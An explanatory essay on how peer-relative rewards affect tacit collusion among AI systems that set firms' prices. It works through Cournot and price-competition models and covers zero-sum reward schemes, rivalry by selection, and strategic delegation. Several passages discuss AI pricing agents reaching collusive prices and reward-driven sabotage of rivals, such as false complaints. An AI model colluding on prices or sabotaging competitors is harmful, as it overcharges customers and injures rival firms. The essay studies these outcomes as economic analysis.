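# Peer-relative rewards and tacit collusion among AI managers

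## The question and the terms it needs

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its own. Relative performance evaluation (RPE) rewards managers for how their firm does compared with other firms, and not just for its own profit. Competition economists study tacit collusion, and people who work on executive pay study RPE. Both subjects matter if firms hand their commercial decisions to AI systems, because somebody then has to choose what those systems pursue. An "AI manager" here is an AI system that makes a firm's main commercial decisions, including pricing, in pursuit of a stated reward, which takes the place of an executive's pay.

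Suppose two rival firms each have an AI manager. While both keep prices high, each firm earns $125,000 a week. If one manager cuts its price, its own firm earns about $141,000 that week and the rival earns about $94,000. The rival then cuts its price too, and each firm earns about $111,000 a week from then on. If the first manager's reward is its own firm's profit, it gains $16,000 once and loses $14,000 in every later week, so the cut lowers its total reward unless the reward puts very little weight on the future. If the reward is instead the firm's profit minus the rival's, it is zero while both prices are high. The same cut raises it to about $47,000 for one week, and it returns to zero when the two firms earn equal amounts again. Because a price war doesn't push this reward below zero, however deep it gets, the threat of one cannot deter the manager from cutting its price.

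Owners may not want a peer-relative reward, because it costs them some profit. *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Aggarwal and Samwick, 1996) shows that in a standard model of price competition, shareholders earn less when their managers' pay falls as rivals' profits rise.

There are no reports of a large company using an AI manager whose reward depends on its peers' results. Conclusions about such managers therefore have to come from economic theory or from research on human executives, pricing software, or language models in simulated markets, none of which matches the case exactly.

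### Why owners compare managers with their peers

Owners usually compare human executives with their peers to allow for luck. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a manager who chooses an effort *e* that the owner cannot see. The owner sees only a result, x = e + ε, where ε covers everything outside the manager's control. Unless pay depends on *x*, the manager has no financial reason to make the effort. But pay that depends on *x* also varies with ε, and a risk-averse manager (one who prefers a smaller certain sum to a somewhat larger uncertain one) needs extra pay to accept that risk. Any information about ε is therefore worth using in the contract, and the results of other firms in the same industry can provide a good deal of it.

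Two delivery companies each earn a profit of $100 million in an ordinary year. Company A's manager finds savings worth $10 million, and company B's manager finds none. Then fuel prices jump and cost each company $30 million, so A reports $80 million and B reports $70 million. A bonus of 1% of profit would have given A's manager $1.1 million without the shock, but gives $0.8 million with it. If fuel costs had fallen by $30 million instead, the bonus would have been $1.4 million for the same work. The gap between the two companies' profits is $10 million in all three cases.

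The comparison also brings in noise of its own. If B's main warehouse burns down, A's manager looks brilliant. Owners can allow for this by subtracting only part of the rival's profit:

reward = own profit − θ × rival's profit

where θ is the peer weight. Suppose shocks common to both firms have variance C and each firm's private luck has variance I. The variance of the reward is then (1 − θ)²C + (1 + θ²)I, which is smallest at θ = C/(C + I). If common shocks have three times the variance of private luck, the best filter subtracts three quarters of the rival's profit. This calculation treats the rival's profit as a thermometer, something the manager reads and cannot heat. In a market with two firms that assumption fails, and the whole question about collusion starts from its failure.

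Holmström's earlier paper, *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), concluded that relative evaluation is useful only for extracting information and that "competition per se is worthless." The insurance argument also requires a manager who dislikes risk, but an AI manager trained to raise its expected reward is risk-neutral in that reward by construction. Holmström notes that with a risk-neutral manager, the owner can hand over the whole result in exchange for a fixed sum and get the best effort with no filter at all. Some of the case for comparison probably survives, because an owner deciding whether to keep a manager would still like to know whether a good year came from skill or from cheap fuel, and because a noisy reward can slow training.

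Human boards do seem to filter out some luck. Gibbons and Murphy (1990), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, looked at 1,668 chief executives of 1,049 corporations between 1974 and 1986 and found strong support for RPE in decisions about both pay and retention. In a working paper of the same title, Gibbons and Murphy (1989) report that, for a given performance of the executive's own firm, raises were smaller and executives were less likely to keep their jobs when the industry or the stock market had done well. But boards still reward some luck. Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, followed 78 American oil and gas companies over 24 years and found that a 10% rise in company value driven by oil prices raised executive pay by 2%. Some of that may be sensible, since Holmström warns that removing the effect of oil prices from oil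 executives' pay entirely would distort their investment decisions.

The choice of peer group, the firms against which an owner compares the manager, matters as much as θ. Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025), in *Crushing the Competition*, distinguish contracts that name specific rivals from contracts that use a stock-market index such as the S&P 500. An index filters out shocks to the whole economy, but most of its firms sell something else, so a manager gains almost nothing by hurting one of them. A manager compared with named rivals has a reason to harm them. Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion*, call this costly sabotage. One likely form they list is setting prices lower than is good for the firm itself, which benefits customers.

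### One market, three prices

The dollar figures for the two firms come from a textbook Cournot market, in which each manager chooses a quantity and the total determines the price. The price is P = 1 − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. A manager therefore cuts the price by selling more. Real AI managers would more often set prices directly, but the quantity version gives simple fractions, and experimenters use it too. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), for example, puts language models in charge of the firms.

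Firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), which is largest at q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2 for any given output of the rival. Firm 2's condition is symmetric, and both conditions hold only when each firm produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. Neither manager can raise its firm's profit by changing only its own output, so this is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and its price is the competitive benchmark. That price is well above the production cost of zero, so firms that each maximize their own profit have some market power even without colluding.

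A single owner of both firms would maximise Q(1 − Q), sell 1/2 in total at a price of 1/2, and earn 1/4. Split evenly, this gives each firm an output of 1/4 and a profit of 1/8. But if firm 2 produces 1/4, firm 1's best reply is 3/8.

| What the firms do | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| Both hold back | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
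| Firm 1 cheats | 3/8 and 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | 3/32 ≈ 0.094 |

Economists often use the first two rows as the ends of a scale called the profit gain, Δ. It is the firms' profit above the competitive level, divided by the difference between monopoly and competitive profit, so Δ is 0 when both firms compete and 1 when both hold back fully.

If the managers meet once, each does better by cheating, and the high price collapses. If they meet repeatedly and each can see what the other did, cheating now can leave a manager worse off later. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, call the weight firms place on future profits the discount factor, δ, so one euro in the next period is worth δ euros now.

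Suppose both managers follow a simple rule: produce 1/4 as long as everybody has done so, and produce 1/3 for ever after anybody departs from it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* works through this rule in this market. Cheating gains 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64 at once. It loses 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72 in each later round, and that stream of losses is worth δ/(1 − δ) × 1/72 today. Holding back is the better choice for a manager rewarded on profit alone when

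δ/(1 − δ) × 1/72 ≥ 1/64, which means δ ≥ 9/17 ≈ 0.53.

This threshold is the critical discount factor, δ*. Subtracting part of the rival's profit from the reward raises δ*, which makes collusion harder.

Most real firms would have a δ well above 9/17. If δ reflects only an interest rate R, then δ = 1/(1 + R), and collusion holds at any rate below 89% per round. For δ to fall below 9/17, something else has to make the future count for little: a good chance that the market disappears, a manager who expects to lose the job, or, with an AI manager, a designer who set δ low. So δ* is most useful for comparing arrangements, which is how Ivaldi and colleagues use it.

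δ* also depends on the market and the punishment. It rises to 4/7 with three firms instead of two, and it is 1/2 with two firms that set prices for identical goods. Harsher punishments lower it. In the same MIT problem set, a rule under which both firms raise output to 3/8 each for one round before settling at 1/3 supports the monopoly price at any δ above about 0.39. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on implicit cartels, uses a harsher carrot-and-stick rule, under which firms produce so much for one round that the price falls to zero, then return to the high price. With this market's numbers, its formula gives a threshold of 1/8.

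When δ falls below δ*, the firms can still hold a price above the competitive benchmark by aiming for less than the full monopoly price. At δ = 0.3, under the ordinary rule of reverting to 1/3, they can hold a price of about 0.43, with a profit gain of roughly 0.8. A reward that pushes δ* above the managers' actual δ may therefore remove less of the overcharge than the word "critical" suggests.

### A high price is not yet collusion

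Any price above 1/3 in this market is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Tacit collusion occurs when firms keep the price up because they expect retaliation for cutting it, and they have neither communicated nor agreed. Explicit collusion, or a cartel, occurs when firms coordinate through an agreement or messages.

Tacit and explicit collusion among petrol stations can look similar to customers. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) describe two stations that see each other's prices and can change their own instantly. Each knows that the other would match any cut immediately, so both could settle at the monopoly price without communicating. The same chapter cites Canadian investigations in which petrol retailers phoned one another to agree on the price and when to raise it. Green and colleagues also distinguish starting a collusive arrangement from running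 it. An economist would call firms that talk once and then follow the plan in silence explicit colluders, while a lawyer might call their arrangement a "tacit agreement". Theory shows that patient firms *can* sustain a high price, but gives little guidance on whether they would reach one without talking. Whether firms communicated matters legally in the United States, where tacit coordination without communication is generally lawful.

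With software, the harder task is telling tacit collusion from a price that is merely high. Many economists follow Joseph Harrington, who defines collusion by a scheme of reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues, quoted in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), write that "collusion is not simply a synonym of high prices". On this view, the evidence has to come from what the firms would do after a price cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) notes that if two language-model pricing agents both charge a high price, the prices alone cannot show whether one would punish the other for undercutting. Calvano and colleagues tested for such punishment directly. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), they forced one algorithm to undercut for a single period, after which the rival's price fell and both prices then recovered.

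High prices can arise without punishment. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, modeled two short-sighted firms that update their pricing algorithms independently. They closed off every channel for collusion they could identify, but the firms' prices still repeatedly climbed to collusive levels. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that simple learning algorithms can lock in a high price without any retaliation. It calls this pattern naive collusion, and a test for punishment would miss it.

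The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though it seems not to matter for measuring harm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome, and cites the argument of Abada and colleagues that the harm to consumers comes from the prices, whatever strategies or learning algorithms produced them. A customer who pays 1/2 instead of 1/3 loses the same amount either way. But the argument about δ* concerns high prices sustained by the threat of a price war. The reward changes what a manager gains by cheating and what it loses in that war. If prices are high because two algorithms never learned what a cut would earn, there is no threat to weaken, and a peer-relative reward would have to work in some other way, if it works at all.

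### What an AI manager's reward consists of

A human executive's reward is mostly money, but an AI manager's can be a training signal, a number that it receives after each decision and is trained to increase. The standard example in this field is Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Developers can also train large language models on such signals. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that the reward function also covers the discounting of future revenue. Whoever designs the training therefore sets δ along with the goal, and could also set θ.

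A language-model agent is a large language model with instructions, memory and tools that let it act over many steps. Its reward can be just a sentence, such as "maximise profit" or "earn more than your competitor". The sentence changes nothing inside the model, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested an instruction to avoid tacit collusion that did not specify how, and its authors regard sensitivity to plain language as a difference between these agents and Q-learning algorithms. An owner who writes θ = 0.5 into a prompt has no guarantee that the agent's choices will reflect a weight of 0.5.

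Owners can also keep the AI managers that do well and replace the others. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small-scale case in which optimising agents' prompts for profit produced prompts that encoded ways of coordinating on price. Similarly, Gibbons and Murphy found that boards judge human executives partly against the market when deciding whom to keep. An owner who replaces the AI manager each time the firm falls behind its competitors has set a peer-relative reward, even if the prompt mentions only profit.

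One system may be subject to all of these pressures at once. A developer's training shapes a language model's behaviour, the firm adds a prompt about profit, and the owner uses quarterly results to decide whether to keep the model. The single θ in the formula represents the combination of these pressures, and the peer weight revealed by the manager's behaviour may differ from the one its owner intended.

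## How being paid against rivals changes the incentive to collude

In the textbook market, two managers who pursue only profit can hold the monopoly price whenever δ is at least 9/17. A peer weight raises that threshold and lowers the price the managers charge if they don't collude. Both effects depend heavily on θ, and the threshold rises only slightly until θ gets close to 1.

This result comes from economic models of human executives. It applies to an AI manager only if the manager maximises the reward in the formula, which a prompt alone can't guarantee.

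### Adding the peer weight

The market is the same as before, and Guigou and de Lamirande (2015), in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, use it too. Both firms sell at the same price, so manager 1's reward, own profit − θ × rival's profit, is

(1 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − θq₂).

Selling one more unit earns the price of that unit but pushes the price down for everybody. The lower price reduces the reward through the firm's own q₁ units and raises it through the rival's q₂ units. These effects balance at

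q₁ = (1 − (1 − θ)q₂)/2.

With θ = 0 this is the old best reply, (1 − q₂)/2. Any positive θ makes the manager sell more for a given output of the rival. If both managers have the same θ, each sells 1/(3 − θ), and the competitive price is

1 − 2/(3 − θ) = (1 − θ)/(3 − θ).

To find δ*, compare what manager 1 gets from holding back, from cheating and from the price war that follows.

- If both firms hold back and sell 1/4, each earns 1/8, so the reward is (1 − θ)/8.
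- If manager 1 cheats while the rival still sells 1/4, its best output is (3 + θ)/8. The price falls to (3 − θ)/8 and the reward is (3 − θ)²/64.
- In the price war both firms sell 1/(3 − θ) for ever, and the reward is (1 − θ)²/(3 − θ)² per round.

Subtracting the first reward from the second gives the one-off gain from cheating, (1 + θ)²/64. Subtracting the third from the first gives the loss in every later round, (1 − θ)(1 + θ)²/(8(3 − θ)²). Holding back pays when the loss, multiplied by δ/(1 − δ), is at least as large as the gain. The (1 + θ)² cancels, which leaves

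δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (3 − θ)²/(8(1 − θ)), or δ* = (3 − θ)²/(17 − 14θ + θ²).

The table puts the gain and the loss on the scale used earlier, where each firm earns $125,000 a week while both hold back.

| Peer weight θ | Competitive price | Reward gained by cheating, once | Reward lost in each later week | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | $15,600 | $13,900 | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | 0.273 | $24,400 | $19,400 | 0.558 |
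| 0.5 | 0.200 | $35,200 | $22,500 | 0.610 |
| 0.75 | 0.111 | $47,900 | $18,900 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 0 | $62,500 | $0 | 1 |

Matsumura and Matsushima (2012), in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior*, also concluded that collusion becomes less stable as managers put more weight on relative performance.

### When the rewards sum to zero

At θ = 1, each manager's reward is the negative of the other's. A cartel can raise the two firms' combined profit, but the managers' combined reward is always zero. Carl Lundgren based a pay scheme on this observation. He first applied for a patent in 1988 and made the case again in a 1996 article, writing that "successful collusion increases absolute profits of firms, but does not increase the relative profits" (quoted in Kopel and Lambertini, 2012, *On the (non) existence of a price equilibrium in delegation games*).

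The threat of a price war can't deter cheating at θ = 1, because a manager that sells 1/2 never gets a negative reward. Its reward is (1/2 − q₂)² when the price is above zero, and zero otherwise. Cheating can also raise the manager's reward without raising the firm's profit. When the rival sells 1/4, the best cheat leaves the cheating firm's profit at $125,000 and cuts the rival's from $125,000 to $62,500.

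*Method and Apparatus for Preventing Oligopoly Collusion*, a granted patent (Lundgren, 2006), acknowledges that if every manager pursues relative profit and the firms have the same costs, the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In an industry with large fixed costs, that price doesn't cover the firms' total costs. Lundgren proposes a public subsidy that leaves relative profits unchanged. Private owners can't count on a subsidy, and they would first have to agree to the scheme.

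Weights (θ) below 1 make collusion modestly harder. The highest interest rate at which the managers can collude drops from 89% per round to 64% at θ = 0.5, and to about 40% at θ = 0.75. If firms discount the future at 10% a year and set output once a year, full collusion breaks down only when θ reaches about 0.95. If they set output weekly and discount at 5% a year, the threshold is more than 0.9995. For an AI manager trained with δ = 0.95 per round, it is about 0.97.

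Managers can also collude partially when δ* rises above their δ. At δ = 0.55, for example, profit-only managers can sustain the full monopoly price of 0.50. Raising θ to 0.5 raises δ* to 0.61, so managers can no longer sustain that price, but they can sustain about 0.46 by restricting output a little less. The competitive price at that θ is 0.20, so most of the overcharge remains.

A moderate peer weight therefore helps customers more in markets where managers weren't already colluding. It immediately cuts the price in those markets from 0.33 to 0.20, regardless of how patient the managers are.

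### Why a worse price war doesn't save the cartel

A peer weight makes cheating more attractive, because harm to the rival now adds to the cheater's reward. But it also lowers the competitive price, so the price war that follows cheating is harsher, which helps to hold a cartel together. Guigou and de Lamirande describe both effects, and the table shows them. When θ rises from 0 to 0.5, the weekly loss in the price war rises from $13,900 to $22,500, which on its own would make collusion easier. But the one-off gain from cheating rises faster, from $15,600 to $35,200, so δ* still goes up.

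The second force reverses once θ passes roughly 0.53. The price war keeps getting worse for the firms as θ rises, but the managers have less and less to lose from it because their reward for holding back shrinks towards zero.

Changing the punishment separates the two forces. Suppose any cheating leads both firms to sell 1 unit each for ever. The price is zero and neither firm can raise it alone, so neither has a reason to stop. This price war is equally bad at every θ. The threshold becomes ((1 + θ)/(3 − θ))², which is 0.11 at θ = 0, 0.36 at θ = 0.5 and 1 at θ = 1. The harsh punishment makes collusion much easier at every peer weight below 1, but collusion still becomes harder as the weight rises.

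The same thing happens when firms set prices for identical goods, which is closer to what pricing software does. Customers all buy from the cheaper firm. Let M be the monopoly profit:

1. While both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns M/2, and each manager's reward is (1 − θ)M/2.
2. A manager that undercuts by a cent takes practically the whole market. Its firm earns M, the rival earns nothing, and the reward is M.
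3. In the price war that follows, the price falls to cost and the reward is zero.

Colluding forever is worth (1 − θ)M/2 divided by (1 − δ), and collusion lasts only if this is at least M. The minimum discount factor is therefore δ* = (1 + θ)/2, which is 0.5 for profit-only managers, 0.75 at θ = 0.5 and 1 at θ = 1. A price war is already as harsh as possible for profit-only managers, so a peer weight can't strengthen the punishment and only adds to the temptation to undercut. The peer weight has more effect here than in the quantity version, but the discount factor of a manager that reprices daily would still easily exceed 0.75.

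Real products are rarely identical, and how similar they are can affect how easy it is to collude. Closer substitutes make collusion harder when managers pursue only their own profit, but Tsukahara (2017) shows in *Collusion stability in a differentiated Cournot duopoly with payoff interdependence* that closer substitutes may make it easier when both managers pursue relative profit.

*Collusive Stability with Relative Performance and Network Externalities* (2024) makes a stronger claim. In its model, each product becomes more valuable as more people use it. When this network effect is weak, the paper agrees with Matsumura and Matsushima, but when the effect is strong enough, it claims that a higher peer weight makes collusion *more* stable. However, the denominator in the model's formula for each firm's output in the price war turns negative at exactly the strength of network effect where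 this reversal begins, so the reversal seems to require firms to produce negative output.

### Unequal weights

Owners set their managers' rewards separately, so they probably won't give the same weight to the comparison with rivals. Guigou and de Lamirande cite figures for large American companies that use relative performance evaluation (RPE), in which the comparison determined from 10% to 100% of performance-based pay. They argue that such differences make collusion easier, so they dispute the common view that RPE prevents it.

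The argument is easiest to follow in the extreme case where manager 1 has a weight of 1 and manager 2 has a weight of 0. If the two compete, firm 1 sells 1/2 and firm 2 sells 1/4. The price is then 1/4, and each manager gets a reward of 1/16.

Now suppose they collude on the monopoly output of 1/2 but give firm 1 two thirds of it. Firm 1 earns 1/6 and firm 2 earns 1/12. Manager 1 is rewarded on the difference between the two profits and manager 2 on its own firm's profit, so each gets 1/12. Either could get 1/9 by cheating. The gain from cheating is 1/36 and the loss in each later round is 1/48, which gives δ* = 4/7, or 0.571. If both managers instead had a weight of 0.5, the average weight would be the same but δ* would be 0.610.

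Collusion can even be easier when the average weight is higher. The formula gives 0.589 for weights of 1 and 0.1, which is still below 0.610.

The mathematics is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "RPE may help collusion". Guigou and de Lamirande also prove that raising either manager's weight, with the other's fixed, always raises δ*. So no combination of weights between 0 and 1 makes collusion easier than for two profit-only managers. Unequal weights protect less against collusion than equal weights would, but δ* is still 0.571, compared with 0.529 for two profit-only managers.

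The result also relies on the managers finding the right split. Guigou and de Lamirande choose the market shares that give both managers the same critical discount factor, a rule that the economist James Friedman proposed in 1971 and called "balanced temptation". In the example, the split is two to one. Two identical firms that have never communicated would more naturally settle on equal shares. Manager 1's reward would then be zero from colluding and 1/16 from competing, so it would not collude at any δ. Whether unequal weights help or hurt a cartel therefore depends on whether the managers can reach an unequal split without communicating. Guigou and de Lamirande assume that they can, but concede that no division is obvious.

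### Gaps in the peer group

With more than two firms, someone has to decide which rivals to include in the comparison. Comparing a firm only with firms in other markets doesn't change δ*, because nothing the manager does in its own market changes the figure it has to beat. A broad average that includes a real rival has little effect. Suppose an owner subtracts the average profit of 500 companies, including the firm's one real rival. Even with a weight of 1 on the average, the weight on that rival is 1/500, and δ* rises only from 0.5294 to 0.5296.

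Naming rivals in the peer group works better, but leaving one out can undo the effect. Suppose a firm competes with firm 2 in one town and firm 3 in another, and its manager's peer group contains only firm 2. In the second town the manager simply maximises profit. If firm 3's manager does too, they can collude at a discount factor of 9/17, just as they could without RPE.

A gap in the peer comparisons matters even when all three firms sell to the same customers. Suppose the firms sell identical goods and compete on price. Manager 1's only peer is firm 2, and manager 2's only peer is firm 3, both with a weight of 1. Manager 3 has no peer and is rewarded on firm 3's profit alone. If the firms split the monopoly profit M equally, managers 1 and 2 get nothing from colluding. But if the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, all three managers get a reward of M/6. Each could get M once by undercutting,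 so collusion holds at any δ of at least 5/6. If firm 1 were manager 3's peer, also with a weight of 1, the gap would close and the three rewards would sum to zero, so no division of the market could give all three managers a positive reward.

Lundgren considers three firms whose managers each try to maximize their own firm's profit minus the average profit of the other two, so each peer group includes every rival. He states, without proof, that the three managers have no reason to collude as a group, but that two may have a reason to collude against the third if the firms' costs differ.

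In the textbook market with no production costs, the competitive price is zero, and any two managers who restrict output together lower their combined reward. If firm 3 instead has a cost of 0.3 per unit, the competitive price is 0.1, the average of the three firms' unit costs. If managers 1 and 2 then choose their outputs jointly, the price doubles to 0.2 and their combined reward rises from 0.07 to 0.08, even though the reward was designed to prevent such price increases. The two managers would still have to keep each other from cheating, and Lundgren suspects, though he says he hasn't proved it, that the temptation to form such pairs is much weaker than the temptation to form an ordinary cartel. He still wants antitrust law to apply to these pairs.

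### Harm to rivals instead of customers

Firm 3 in this example sells below its cost whether or not the other two collude. Its manager accepts the loss because selling less would raise the price its rivals receive, whereas a manager paid only on profit would shut the firm down.

The same logic applies to decisions other than output. An action that costs a manager's own firm *k* and its rival *h* raises the manager's reward whenever θ*h* is greater than *k*. At θ = 0.5, a manager gains by spending $40,000 of the firm's money to cost a rival $100,000, even if the firm gets nothing in return. This is the costly sabotage that Bloomfield and colleagues describe.

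Customers gain when a manager beats its rival by cutting prices, but they gain nothing and may lose a supplier when the manager buys up a scarce input to keep it from the rival or floods the rival's complaints desk with false claims. The algebra of δ* leaves out these differences because managers in the model choose only how much to sell.

Lundgren concedes that his scheme gives managers a direct incentive to sabotage their rivals. He thinks criminal penalties deter this well enough, and he suggests cancelling any pay that a manager gains from sabotage at a rival, even where nobody can prove who did it. These measures might be enough to deter arson, but they are less convincing for conduct that is legal or hard to tell from ordinary tough competition.

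Low prices may not last, because a price war at θ = 1 drives the price down to cost, and a firm with rent and salaries to pay can't survive long at that price. If one firm closes, the other can charge the cartel price of 1/2 and earn 1/4, instead of the 1/8 it would earn in a cartel. A manager with θ = 1 has more to gain from the closure than a profit-only manager would, because its reward is zero while two equal firms compete and rises to $250,000 a week, on the earlier scale, once there is no rival profit to subtract. A strong peer weight can therefore prevent a cartel but still lead to a monopoly, unless new firms can enter easily.

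### Survival as an unwritten comparison

Replacing managers whose firms fall behind is also a peer-relative reward, and it affects prices too. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that firms that don't maximise profit can outlast those that do when firms have market power. Economists had long argued that competition would weed out such firms, whatever their managers intended. But a firm may give up some profit in a way that costs its competitors more, which hurts its own chances of survival less than theirs. Schaffer calls this "spiteful" behaviour.

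Suppose both firms in the two-firm market start at the competitive output of 1/3 and earn 1/9, about 0.111, each. If firm 1 raises its output to 1/2, the price falls to 1/6. Firm 1's profit drops to 0.083, but firm 2, still selling 1/3, earns only 0.056. A profit-maximising manager wouldn't make this change. But if the less profitable manager loses its job, the change means that manager 2 is dismissed and manager 1 is kept on.

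In Vega-Redondo's 1997 model, some firms revise their output each round by copying whichever firm earned the most in the previous round. Occasionally a firm makes a mistake and picks an output at random. As mistakes become very rare, the firms spend almost all their time at the output where price equals marginal cost. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) sets out the model and extends this result to a wider class of games.

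Copying drives prices down because all the firms sell at one price. While that price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most, so the others copy its output. Whenever all the firms sell the same amount at a price other than cost, a single mistake in the right direction is enough to start moving the price toward cost. Once the price equals cost, a single mistake can't raise it for long, because the other firms won't copy it. For example, if two firms each sell 1/2 and one cuts its output to 1/3, the price rises to 1/6, but the firm that made the cut earns 0.056 while the other earns 0.083.

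This is the θ = 1 outcome because ranking two firms by profit means checking whether π₁ − π₂ is positive, and that difference is the reward at θ = 1. The outcome is the same even if the managers don't know about the comparison and can't plan. An owner who tells an AI manager to maximise profit, but replaces it whenever it falls behind its rival, is pushing prices towards marginal cost, which few owners would do on purpose.

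The result depends on the firms being alike. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) shows that, in theory, even the slightest difference in fixed costs breaks it. Suppose each firm sells 0.5 at a price of zero, and firm 1 cuts its output to 0.45. The price rises to 0.05, so firm 1 earns 0.0225 and firm 2 earns 0.025 before fixed costs. If fixed costs are equal, firm 2 has no reason to copy the cut. If firm 1's fixed costs are lower by 0.01, however, firm 1 makes the higher profit, so firm 2 copies the cut and the price rises to 0.1. Steps like this can take the firms to any common level of output. But in an experiment by the same researchers, prices near marginal cost were still a good prediction, so the theoretical weakness may matter less than it seems.

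The length of the game seems to matter more. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had people run firms for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, compared with around 50 rounds in earlier experiments. Participants saw everyone's output and profit but didn't know the formula linking the two. In a two-firm market, each firm could earn 10 points a round at the marginal-cost price, 40 at the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 69 if both sold as little as possible.

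For the first 50 rounds the participants behaved much as Vega-Redondo's model predicts, and output was very high. Output then began to fall, often reaching the Nash level after about 100 rounds, and kept falling until pairs were close to full collusion and groups of three were much of the way there. The participants had stopped copying the most profitable firm and moved towards matching each other's output and repeating any change that had raised their own profit. Matching punished a firm that expanded and rewarded one that cut back, so it worked as a threat even though, as far as Friedman and colleagues could tell, the participants never learned what their best reply was.

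Those participants were free to drop a rule that was earning them 10 points a round. A manager that loses its job for ranking second does not have that freedom, so the experiment is better evidence about copying as a habit than about selection by rank. It does suggest that peer-relative pressure fades if it comes only from how managers learn and not from their reward.

Selection can also favor collusion if the ranking covers several markets. Suppose a software company supplies AI managers to shops in many towns and each year keeps the version with the highest profit. In one town, two managers hold back and earn 1/8 each per round. In another, two managers compete and earn 1/9 each. A manager ranked only within its own town gains nothing by holding back. But if the company ranks managers across all the towns on a full year's profit, the colluding pair beats the competing pair, and the company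 copies the colluders into every shop it supplies.

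## Why owners might reward a manager for its rivals' success

A peer weight can lower prices only if owners choose one. The usual reason to choose one is to filter out luck, but that reasoning assumes that rivals don't react to how a manager behaves. In a market with few firms they do react, so an owner may earn more profit by giving the manager a goal other than profit. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) developed this idea, which economists call strategic delegation. In these models, owners prefer aggressive managers when firms choose quantities and restrained managers when firms choose prices. An owner whose AI manager sets prices would therefore often want a negative θ, which adds part of the rival's profit to the manager's reward.

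### Aggression with quantities, restraint with prices

In the textbook quantity market, two managers that pursue only profit each sell 1/3, and each firm earns about $111,000 a week. Suppose owner 1 publicly gives its manager θ = 1 before the firms choose their outputs, while owner 2's manager still pursues only profit. Manager 1 now sells 1/2 whatever its rival does, so manager 2 does best by cutting back to 1/4. Firm 1 earns $125,000 and firm 2 earns $62,500. Owner 1 makes as much as it would in a cartel, even though its manager isn't trying to maximise profit.

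The advantage disappears if both owners try this. When both managers have θ = 1/3, neither owner can gain by changing its own manager's weight. Each firm sells 3/8 and earns about $94,000. Both owners would be better off with profit-only managers, but an owner who switched back alone would earn only $90,000. The 1996 working paper by Aggarwal and Samwick lists only lopsided outcomes for this kind of market, with one aggressive firm and one that gives way. The equal outcome described here also exists. The price is 1/4 in both the equal and lopsided outcomes, below the competitive benchmark of 1/3.

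Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, studied bonuses based on sales rather than on comparison with rivals. A sales bonus has a similar effect because the manager gives more weight to the revenue from an extra unit than to the cost of making it. *Organizational design* (2010) credits Salas Fumás (1992) and Miller and Pazgal (2001) with applying the same strategic reasoning to rewards that depend on rivals' profits.

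Price competition reverses the advice because a rival usually answers a higher price by raising its own. Suppose two firms sell similar products at no cost, and each sells

1 − its own price + half the rival's price.

Half of the sales a firm loses by raising its price go to its rival. If both managers have the same θ and choose prices once, each charges 2/(3 + θ).

| θ | What the manager does with the rival's profit | Price | Profit per firm |
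|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | subtracts a third | 0.60 | 0.420 |
| 0 | ignores it | 0.67 | 0.444 |
| −1/3 | adds a third | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| −1 | adds all of it | 1.00 | 0.500 |

The owners' choices lead to θ = −1/3, where neither owner gains by changing its own manager's reward. At θ = −1 the firms would charge the monopoly price, but either owner could then raise its firm's profit from 0.500 to 0.521 by making its manager less generous to the rival. The profit gain (Δ) at θ = −1/3 is about 0.44, which means the firms get about 44% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit.

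The managers choose a price once and nobody threatens anybody, so this is a supracompetitive price without tacit collusion.

Owners reward a manager more for its rival's success when the firms' products are more alike. If *d* is the share of a firm's lost sales that go to its rival, the owners settle on a weight of −*d*/(2 − *d*). That is −1/3 when half the lost sales go to the rival and −0.82 when nine tenths do. Owners of firms with very similar products have the most to lose from a price war, so they have the most reason to avoid a manager that favors one.

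### The pay of American executives

Aggarwal and Samwick argued that this explains why so few American companies cut executives' pay when rivals do well. In their data, pay usually rose instead.

They used pay records for the five highest-paid executives at each of about 1,500 large companies in 1993 and 1994, and kept only the manufacturers. They then estimated how an executive's pay changed with the dollar returns to the firm's own shareholders and with the returns those shareholders would have earned if the firm had matched the average of its rivals, defined as the other companies in the same narrow industry. The main regression had 5,548 observations.

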